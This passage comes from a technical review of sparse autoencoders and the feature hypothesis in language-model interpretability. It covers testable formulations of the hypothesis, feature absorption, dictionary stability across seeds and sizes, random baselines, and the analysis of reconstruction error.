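The prediction about dictionaries can't be refuted unless we limit what counts as a dictionary. A dictionary with one atom per data point would fit an untrained network or a table of random numbers as perfectly as it fits a trained network.

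Testing on new data doesn't solve the problem if the dictionary can be arbitrarily large. In two dimensions, 100 atoms spaced evenly around a circle put every vector within 1.8 degrees of an atom, so one active atom can reconstruct any vector with a squared error of at most 0.1 percent of its squared length. The same accuracy takes more than 4,000 atoms in three dimensions, and the number grows exponentially with dimension. A good fit in a layer with thousands of dimensions is therefore informative only if the dictionary is small compared with the number of atoms needed to cover every direction this closely.

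Limiting only the number of atoms (feature directions) in the dictionary doesn't make the claim testable. For a layer of 512 neurons, 1,024 atoms can rebuild every vector exactly, with one positive and one negative atom for each neuron, but up to 512 of them would be active at once. The claim must also limit the number of atoms active on one input and the reconstruction error, and require that later layers use the atoms' values. Researchers have to set all of these requirements before the test. Otherwise, someone whose dictionary of a million atoms fails can ask for ten million or dismiss the remaining error as noise.

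*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows that limits on size and sparsity can make the equation a demanding claim. The paper assumes that $M$ atoms rebuild every activation vector exactly, with at most $K$ active for each vector and no negative values. No two different combinations of $K$ atoms may give nearly the same vector. This condition excludes a dictionary with one atom per data point, because similar inputs would have nearly parallel atoms. The features must also occur in every combination of $K$, with varied values.

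Under these conditions, the dictionary is the only exact one of its size and sparsity, and no exact dictionary of any size can represent every input with fewer than $K$ active atoms. An exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ atoms needs at least $2K$ active atoms on some inputs. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by coining "sidewalktree", but would then need two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree", to describe a tree on its own.

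The theorem makes the strong claim easier to refute, because two different dictionaries that both met its conditions could not both be right. It doesn't show that the atoms exist. Real features violate one of the conditions because some are nested; a text about greyhounds, for example, is always about dogs. For nested features, Peng and colleagues prove a separate result, which guarantees recovery of when each feature is active but not of its exact direction.

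Actual dictionaries are also too small and only approximate. Smith wrote in 2024 that stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that a wide, well-tuned autoencoder should converge on a true set of features. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues derive a more precise prediction. A dictionary of $m$ atoms, trained with the right sparsity to nearly the lowest possible error, should contain a close approximation of every true atom that is active often enough. The threshold is a constant $C$ times the combined frequency of all true atoms outside the $m$ most common.

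Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms of smaller ones, and dictionaries trained on different data should share the atoms common in both. Large enough dictionaries should also have latents for both broad features and their narrower varieties. However, $C$ is unknown, so the theorem gives no clear threshold for passing these tests. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. With the constant set to 1, that is only 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096, so most atoms could change as dictionaries grew without refuting the prediction.

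### When a failed dictionary is the method's fault

Several steps separate the strong claim from a trained sparse autoencoder, and any of them can fail even if the claim is true. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of atoms for each activation vector. The encoder instead estimates that combination in one pass, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

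The training objective can also favour the wrong atoms. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, and every text about a dog activates both with value 1. Rebuilding $w_1 + w_2$ from the true atoms takes a total activation of 2. A single unit-length atom halfway between them takes only 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is smaller. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites a proof that the best two-atom dictionary for such a pair consists of the broader feature's direction (here "animal") and this combined direction. A perfectly trained autoencoder would then miss the true "dog" atom.

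Training may not even reach that optimum. In the same paper's simulations, reconstruction became accurate within a few thousand updates, but the atoms turned slowly towards the true directions and never fully aligned with them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows mathematically that autoencoders also underestimate the strength of features whose directions overlap with others, sometimes so much that the wrong feature looks strongest.

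*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that failure to find a clean feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the variable. The search may have used the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or data. This is reasonable, but the hypothesis is untestable if its defenders can always blame the method, so experiments need controls that limit when they can do so.

The most direct control is to test the method on synthetic data built from known features. The strong claim's equation is then true by construction, so any failure must come from the method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs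 recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, so we could conclude little about a real network from the same failure there. The fourth design recovered 99.9 percent when all features were equally common, which shows that an autoencoder can find nearly all the true directions, at least in a toy model.

Synthetic data can also show which part of the method failed. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, replaced the encoder with a program that searches for the best combination of atoms for each vector. This didn't close the gap when the program used the autoencoder's atoms, but with the true atoms it recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from training. The learned atoms were therefore the main problem. Nobody can run the test with true atoms on a language model, because its true atoms are unknown.

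Random baselines guard against the opposite mistake of accepting a meaningless dictionary as a success. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the atoms or the encoder weights at random values, or kept the atoms close to their random starting points, and trained the rest of the autoencoder. If such a dictionary scores nearly as well as a fully trained one, the score is poor evidence that training found the network's features. Another baseline is to train the dictionary on an untrained network to check how much of the score depends on what the network learned.

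Training dictionaries with several random seeds shows whether their atoms depend on the starting point. If the atoms differ between runs, that counts against the strong claim, provided that the dictionaries meet the agreed limits and the method reliably finds known features in comparable synthetic data. If the different atoms span the same subspaces, the result favors the additive claim over the strong one, although strongly correlated one-dimensional features could produce the same pattern. The runs must also start independently. Shi and colleagues describe a type of dictionary that seemed stable because every run began from the same atoms.

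### Claims about one feature at a time

Besides naming the model, layer, feature and data, a testable claim must, according to Lee and colleagues, say whether it concerns how the model represents the feature or whether it uses it. For a feature whose correct value on input $x$ is $y(x)$, the claim about representation is that some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(W a(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

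Here $a(x)$ is the activation vector, $D$ is the distribution of inputs, $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction and $\varepsilon$ is the average error allowed. A linear probe therefore has to be accurate enough on the chosen data. The claim about use requires a specified intervention to change the output as a different value of the feature would.

In Othello-GPT, for example, a probe that classifies squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" meets a 1 percent error limit, but a probe that classifies them as black, white or empty does not. To test whether the network uses the first classification, a researcher would change its internal representation of a square from "mine" to "theirs" and check whether the predicted legal moves changed to match.

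This formulation is stricter than the strong claim in one respect. It requires that a weighted sum recover the feature's value, and superposition can prevent this. A failed probe can therefore refute the claim that a feature is linearly readable without refuting the claim that it has a direction.

If the weak claim names the feature it is about, its defenders can't give their usual reply to a counterexample, that the claim doesn't cover that feature. Lee and colleagues add that one label can cover different features. For example, the gender difference between "king" and "queen" differs from gender bias in a sentence about a nurse. New models also keep appearing, and a result about one may not hold for the next.

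Statistical tests don't solve this problem. Showing that activation vectors don't follow a Gaussian distribution isn't enough, because many nonlinear codes would also produce that result. The weak claim is better understood as an existence claim, which one good example would prove. In the discussion of the essay, Smith described the well-supported version as the finding that at least one thing is represented as a direction, and conceded that going from there to "some or many" might be a leap.

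### False, or true but uninterpretable

One reader of Smith's essay argued that existing methods could not show whether the strong claim is false or is true but involves features people cannot understand, because in either case researchers would find latents they couldn't explain. Another reader asked what experiment could distinguish the two cases even in principle. One suggestion was to define features without relying on human interpretation.

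Smith proposed looking for mechanisms that don't fit the feature model, which can be done without knowing what the mechanisms mean. One example was the weekday circle, which a defender could perhaps describe as single directions only by adding "a lot of epicycles". But the circle may consist of seven separate states, so the curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters is now a better example.

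Someone then asked whether the MLP layers of a transformer were already such structures. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation, but said that *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested another, in which MLPs approximately manipulate feature directions and anything else they do acts like noise. Researchers can test this by removing the part that doesn't fit and measuring whether the output changes. The test works even if no one can interpret the atoms.

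### Six kinds of claim about a feature

Even a successful test may support less than it seems to. The six-level scale of Shi and colleagues, introduced earlier, includes accurate reading (accessibility, level 2), intervention through the claimed pathway (causal deployment, level 5) and prediction of new changes (mechanistic faithfulness, level 6). The other three levels are:

- **Representation (level 1):** some decoder predicts the feature from the activation vector better than a guess made without it.
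- **Identification (level 3):** a method recovers the feature's own direction.
- **Functional substitution (level 4):** replacing the activation vector with its reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour.

Passing one level doesn't guarantee passing those below it. For instance, a dictionary can preserve a model's output even if its atoms are wrong, which satisfies level 4 but not level 3. Besides faithfulness, the strong claim requires identification and substitution for whole layers.

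### Which failures count

The strong claim allows a few exceptions, so one odd feature in one small network doesn't refute it. Failures are stronger evidence against it when they recur across models, affect behaviour and persist after researchers have tested the method on known features. The last column of the table lists the section with the evidence.

| Finding | Does it count against the strong claim? | Section |
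|---|---|---|
| Well-fitting dictionaries keep disagreeing about the atoms | Yes, if the method finds known features in comparable data | Whether dictionaries recover one true set of features |
| An autoencoder misses features in synthetic data | No, the method failed | Whether dictionaries recover one true set of features |
| The reconstruction error still affects the output as dictionaries grow and improve | Yes | What dictionaries leave unexplained |
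| Circuits over atoms work only with the reconstruction error added back | Yes, if better dictionaries don't help | Whether feature circuits and interventions reproduce behaviour |
| Steering fails for one concept | Only weakly, since the direction may be wrong | Whether feature circuits and interventions reproduce behaviour |
| The network computes with a curve in several dimensions | Yes, but not against the additive claim | Features with several dimensions, and codes that do not add |
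| A vector's length encodes position instead of strength | Yes, and against the additive claim too | Features with several dimensions, and codes that do not add |
| The network knows a fact that has no atom | No, the fact may be in the weights | The view that much knowledge is never explicitly represented |
| Neurons compute nonlinear functions of features | No, the claim allows this | Computing logical functions with shared neurons |
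| A probe can read a property the network never uses | No, but it weakens probes as evidence | Linearly readable XORs that the network seems not to need |
| Single neurons respond to combinations of variables | No, feature directions need not follow the neuron axes | Mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons |

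## Whether dictionaries recover one true set of features

The strong feature hypothesis predicts that dictionaries converge on one set of atoms as they grow, but the sparsest dictionary doesn't necessarily match the network's features.

### Six atoms or nine

Smith illustrates the problem with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes by six perpendicular unit vectors, and every picture shows one coloured shape. The activation vector for a blue square is $c + s$, the sum of the vectors for blue and square. A dictionary with one atom for each colour and each shape reconstructs every activation vector exactly, but so does a dictionary with one atom for each of the nine combinations.

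| | Six atoms | Nine atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a blue square | $1 \cdot c + 1 \cdot s$ | $\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}$ |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activation values | 2 | 1.41 |
| Atoms needed for 100 colours and 100 shapes | 200 | 10,000 |

The nine atoms have the smaller sparsity penalty, whether the penalty is the number of active latents or the sum of their values. Neither dictionary has any reconstruction error, so training favours the nine atoms once the dictionary is large enough to include them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to explain why large dictionaries may learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

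The nine-atom dictionary is sparser but describes this network less well, because the network stores colour and shape separately. A neuron in the next layer that responds to anything blue needs only one of the six atoms as input. In the nine-atom dictionary, the same neuron has three inputs, "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", and a researcher has to notice that all three are blue. If the training data contained no blue triangles, the nine-atom dictionary would also have no atom for them and could reconstruct one only roughly, whereas the six atoms would reconstruct it exactly.

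The nine atoms do better only because colour and shape always occur together and at fixed strengths. None of the nine can represent blue alone, so they would fail on a text that mentions blue but no shape. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't cover the example, because the strengths never vary and no shape is both red and blue.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found that a latent can split into several as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in Gemma-2-2B, with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". Splits like these are easy to recognise and sometimes useful.

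A split doesn't prove that the network makes the finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data made of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 atoms had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two atoms, for every sparsity penalty up to a fairly high value. The training objective can therefore favor splitting even when the data has no finer structure.

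Chanin and colleagues identified a more damaging pattern, which they named absorption. A latent for a general feature stays off on some inputs that have the feature, and a latent for something more specific represents it instead. To see when this happens, they built vectors from four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four.

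They then made the second feature occur only when the first was present. The first latent now switched off whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's atom became the sum of both directions. This combined atom is like "animal plus dog" in the earlier example, and it lowers the penalty for the same reason as "blue square".

Absorption also happens in language models. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It was inactive on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter there and the model could spell the word. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active as the S latent normally is, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction.

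Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by setting latents to zero. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered the score of the letter S by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they first removed the S direction from the "short" latent's atom, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Average rates reached about 35 percent of the cases that the probe classified correctly, and they rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These figures cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand. They are probably too low, because the measure counts only cases where a single latent takes over completely. Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging, in which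 one latent merges several correlated features. Changing the dictionary size tends to reduce one of these errors while increasing the other.

None of this is evidence against the strong claim. The claim was true by construction in the artificial data, and in Gemma the S direction existed and the model used it. The autoencoder failed to learn a latent that was active whenever the feature was. This failure is serious for safety because a latent that seems to detect deception could stay off for one kind of deception that has its own latent.

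### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries of different sizes contain the same units. They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and also used two from Gemma Scope. Their method, stitching, inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it rises, the two dictionaries overlap, and the new latent should replace an old one.

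Latents mostly reduced the error when their atoms had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 met this condition when compared with the dictionary half its size. One of them was for the phrase "make sure". The strong claim would predict this result if a layer has more features than a small dictionary can hold.

The remaining latents fit less well with the hope that larger dictionaries approach the true list. Many were more specific versions of old latents, and some resembled several old latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To check whether atoms break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activation vectors. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each atom.

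The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The atom for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model given descriptions of an atom's parts picked the right atom from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

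There are at least two explanations for the Einstein result. The network may represent Einstein with a combination of more general features, in which case the atom is like "blue square". Or the network may have a separate Einstein direction, and the autoencoder absorbed the general features into it, just as "short" absorbed the letter S. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the atoms, so part of the Einstein atom may be specific to him. Shi and colleagues also point out that the test used only the atoms, without measuring activations or intervening on them. Under either explanation, the dictionary's atom isn't a basic unit, but basic units could still exist.

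There is some evidence that certain units persist across dictionary sizes. The parts found by the meta-SAE closely resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent dictionary, and substituting those latents for the parts made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether a unique, complete and indivisible set of units exists. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

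### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different random seeds and therefore different starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, maximising the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by atoms gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

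Leask and colleagues had run a similar check as a control, with much higher agreement:

| Model | Latents in each dictionary | Latents shared by two seeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 94% | Leask and colleagues |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Leask and colleagues required only a similar atom somewhere in the other dictionary. But Paulo and Belrose also found that within a single model, Pythia 160M, agreement fell as dictionaries grew. If the strong claim were true, we would expect agreement to rise, unless the extra latents represent rare features that the method can't recover reliably.

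Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only a little. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run still appeared in no other run, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero. Many of the unshared latents still had convincing descriptions. One was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description could predict well where the latent was active. A catalogue from a single run would therefore miss many latents that people can interpret.

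Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported agreement above 90 percent. Longer training increased agreement, and the most frequently active latents tended to recur in every run, as Peng and colleagues' theory would predict for common features. However, Paulo and Belrose learned that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed, which may explain why another team had found good matches between neighbouring layers and makes that result less impressive.

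Later work suggests that the unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that stable latents carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve predictions. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text and have weak individual effects. They also lie mainly in subspaces that recur between runs, so dictionaries trained from different seeds may represent the same information with different latents. This favours the additive claim but doesn't rule out the strong one.

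The 42 percent overlap in Pythia is not enough to refute the strong claim, because the method doesn't reliably find known features. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data with unequal feature frequencies, even the best design, TopK, found only 43 percent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. Two such dictionaries could agree on the common features and fill their remaining places with different wrong atoms. They would then disagree about more than half of their latents even though the strong claim was true.

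High agreement would not prove the claim either. Absorption lowers the training loss, so independent runs may produce the same error. For example, ten dictionaries could agree perfectly while all wrongly combining "starts with S" with "short".

### Random networks and random atoms

People often judge dictionaries by whether their latents have accurate descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the latent.

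For the largest model, scores for trained and random networks overlapped across layers. Scores were near chance only in a control where the same word received a new random vector each time it appeared. In smaller models the trained networks did better, and Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference for a one-layer transformer. Still, readable latents in a large model are weak evidence that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

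One possible reason is that text is already sparse before it reaches the network. If the input is a sum of feature directions, $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_i f_i\,(W d_i)$$

Multiplying a sparse sum of directions by a matrix $W$ gives a sum of new directions with the same sparse values, even if $W$ is random. In small simulations, random layers with ReLUs also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

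The trained and random networks did differ in the range of tokens that activated each latent. In random networks, most latents at every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that average description scores fail to show what autoencoders learn from training, not that autoencoders learn nothing from it.

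Korznikov and colleagues' baselines keep the trained network and randomise part of the autoencoder instead. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens. In the baseline that kept atoms near their random starting points, each atom's cosine similarity with its starting point had to stay at 0.8 or higher. These are the headline comparisons with fully trained autoencoders:

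| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of reading a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline with partly movable atoms, which performed best overall, is less random than it sounds, because training can move the atoms considerably towards real features. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees from its starting direction. Even if a true feature is perpendicular to that direction, the atom can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this space.

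Completely fixed atoms are a fairer control, and they did clearly worse on some tests, explaining only 0.58 of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. But they matched full training at reading a concept from a single latent, with an accuracy of 0.70 at one level of sparsity. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

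These baselines weaken the case for the strong claim more than they strengthen the case against it. Defenders can no longer rely on readability alone, even across millions of latents, to show that dictionaries uncover the network's real units.

### When recovery is guaranteed

More data alone won't necessarily solve these problems. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that the training problem has no unique solution in general. Some solutions have zero reconstruction loss but don't recover interpretable features. Training can also get stuck at solutions with absorption, which arise naturally from hierarchies of concepts. The paper proposes feature anchoring to make the problem better determined.

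Recovery is possible under stricter conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that if the true features are extremely sparse, the best autoencoder is unique and recovers them exactly. Otherwise some features may vanish, and the paper recommends giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents an algorithm that adjusts the latents' biases during training and provably recovers every feature if the activations follow a particular statistical model. Shi and colleagues caution that readable latents don't show that a real network meets such theorems' conditions.

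Other methods try to prevent splitting and absorption directly. A Matryoshka autoencoder must rebuild each activation vector first with a small group of latents, then with larger groups that include it. If "starts with S" is in the small group and "short" is not, the S latent has to be active on "short" for the small group to rebuild the vector well. However, this nesting imposes a hierarchy that the network may not use. In Korznikov and colleagues' data with unequal frequencies, the Matryoshka design recovered some moderately common features that others missed, but lost some of the most common. Those features had no hierarchy, so the experiment didn't test how well the design prevents splitting and absorption.

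Researchers have also improved TopK autoencoders by training two at once and forcing their latents to match. This makes the dictionaries more consistent, but we can no longer use their agreement to judge whether the network has one true set of features.

The failures so far count mainly against the method, because sparse autoencoders make the same kinds of error on synthetic data built from sparse linear features, where the strong claim is true. A better test would use a method that reliably recovers rare and nested features in synthetic data. If independent runs of that method on a language model found the same individual atoms, the strong claim would still require those atoms to account for everything that later layers use.

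## What dictionaries leave unexplained

A dictionary's reconstruction error is compatible with the strong feature hypothesis if the error doesn't affect the network's output, or if a better dictionary could decompose it into features. Both conditions are hard to check because standard error measures can make a poor dictionary look nearly perfect.

### How researchers measure the error

Most papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

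$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and a dictionary that always returns the average has an FVU of 1. A dictionary that explains 80 percent of the variance has an FVU of 0.2.

The other common measure concerns behaviour. A researcher puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, runs the remaining layers and records how much the model's prediction loss rises. Many papers convert this rise into a score called loss recovered:

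$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Deleting a whole layer's activations raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. For example, the parameter decomposition described earlier raised a small model's loss by only 0.28, but that was enough to set the model back to an early stage of its training. If deletion had raised the loss by 10, the same result would count as 97 percent of loss recovered. Shi and colleagues add that some papers delete activations by setting them to zero and others by setting them to their average, so scores from the two groups aren't comparable.

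Variance explained can mislead even more. In many language models, a few numbers in the activation vector become enormous at certain tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these massive activations put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in middle layers along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well even if it reconstructs the others poorly. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance in all the other directions.

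A direction's variance is also a weak predictor of its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the vector for a concept into two parts. The smaller part, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, held 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the rest of the vector was swapped. A dictionary could therefore explain more than 90 percent of the variance and still miss the part with the larger effect on the output.

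A similar problem occurs outside language. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports a dictionary that explained 96.8 percent of the variance in an astronomy model's activations, but reconstruction quality didn't predict which of fifteen dictionaries would work for interventions. Three dictionaries that differed only in their random seeds scored 63, 64 and 46 percent on the same causal test.

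### Figures from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so up to a third was missing even with 34 million atoms. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries with about 60 active latents followed the curve

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. The curve gives an FVU of 0.31 for 16,000 latents and 0.22 for a million. It never falls below 0.186, although this floor is an extrapolation beyond the largest dictionary.

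More recent figures are in the same range when few latents are active. With 64 active latents, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries left 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the remaining error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that residuals for Gemma 3 4B fell from 0.28 to 0.22 as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128. The paper treats residuals of this size as small, which is reasonable for comparing models but not for claiming that features account for everything.

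Dictionaries can score much better if they don't have to be sparse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that recovered 99.7 percent of the loss, with about 1,900 latents active at a time in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With that many active atoms, even a dictionary unrelated to the model's features could reconstruct most vectors well, so the score is little evidence for the strong claim.

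### The linear and nonlinear parts of the error

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Logan Smith, not Lewis Smith, and Tegmark, 2024) is the most detailed study of the error, and it tests how much of the error a linear function of the original activation vector $x$ can predict. If a dictionary lacks an atom for a feature with direction $d$ and value $f$, the error contains $f d$. When $d$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other active features, $f = d \cdot x$, so the missing piece is $(d \cdot x)\,d$, a linear function of $x$. The encoder's mistakes are harder to predict this way because the encoder switches latents on and off.

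Across dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear prediction explained 15 to 72 percent of the error vector's variance, averaged over its coordinates. The share was lower for larger dictionaries, as we would expect if they had learned some of the missing features. A linear function also explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length.

This second result is informative because squared length isn't usually a linear function of a vector. It becomes one if the vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are either off or on at a fixed strength. Suppose the features have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ and strengths 2 and 3. The probe $2d_1 + 3d_2$ gives 4 when only the first is on, 9 when only the second is on and 13 when both are, which are the squared lengths. Linear probes predicted the squared lengths of the original activation vectors almost perfectly,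 which fits the idea that these vectors are mostly sums of sparse features. The predictions were noticeably worse for the part of the error that wasn't linearly predictable.

Engels and colleagues call this part nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, when the number of active latents was held fixed. In other layers it fell slightly. The linear part of the error shrank with larger dictionaries, so the nonlinear part made up a growing share of the total.

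The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differed less in other tests. New dictionaries trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and descriptions of their latents were about 5 percentage points less accurate. Putting either part back into the reconstruction lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, so later layers do not ignore the nonlinear error.

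In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that substituting a dictionary's reconstruction for an activation vector raised a model's loss much more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. Later experiments found no such gap when they instead moved the vector along the difference between two real activation vectors. Random directions are a weak comparison because activations rarely vary along them, so training puts little pressure on the network to respond to them.

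### Four explanations and their predictions

There are at least four explanations for the remaining error, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Expected result as dictionaries grow | If correct, is the strong claim false? |
|---|---|---|
| Very many rare features | The error keeps falling, and new latents represent ever rarer things. | No |
| Curved features | The error falls slowly, and many new latents cover the same curves. | Yes, but the additive claim survives |
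| Imperfect encoders or atoms | Part of the error remains until the method improves. | No |
| Structure that isn't a sparse sum | The error levels off unless more latents are active. | Yes, if later layers use this structure |

### Rare features

The first explanation is Olah's argument about San Francisco coffee shops in Anthropic's July 2024 notes. The dictionary had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, so the total number of features could exceed a billion. Olah added that networks might also have features for memorised passages, each of which is active on almost no other text. Such features could make up the vast majority of all features, even though each matters little, and the rarest might be impossible to find without far more efficient methods.

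Lewis Smith's objection still applies, because a model could represent each shop with a combination of common features. Some evidence supports the rest of the account, since the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries learned features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods roughly in order of how often each is mentioned in text.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) calculated how much error comes from the rare features a dictionary misses. If the $i$th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and each latent learns one feature, starting with the most common, then the features missed by $N$ latents contribute an error proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. This error keeps falling toward zero as $N$ grows, but it may fall so slowly that it appears to level off.

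The value of $\alpha$ is unknown, but one speculative estimate, based on how fast language models improve with size, puts it between 0.07 and 0.34. In that range, making a dictionary 100 times larger would still leave 21 to 72 percent of the error from missing features. The apparent floor for Gemma 2 9B was measured on dictionaries whose sizes span a factor of about 64, so it can't rule out a long tail of rare features.

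Rare features explain the errors on individual tokens less well. Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones, and that multiplying the small dictionary's error on each token by a constant predicts the large one's well. If rare features caused nearly all the error, we would expect it to drop sharply on tokens whose features only the larger dictionary had learned.

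### Curved features

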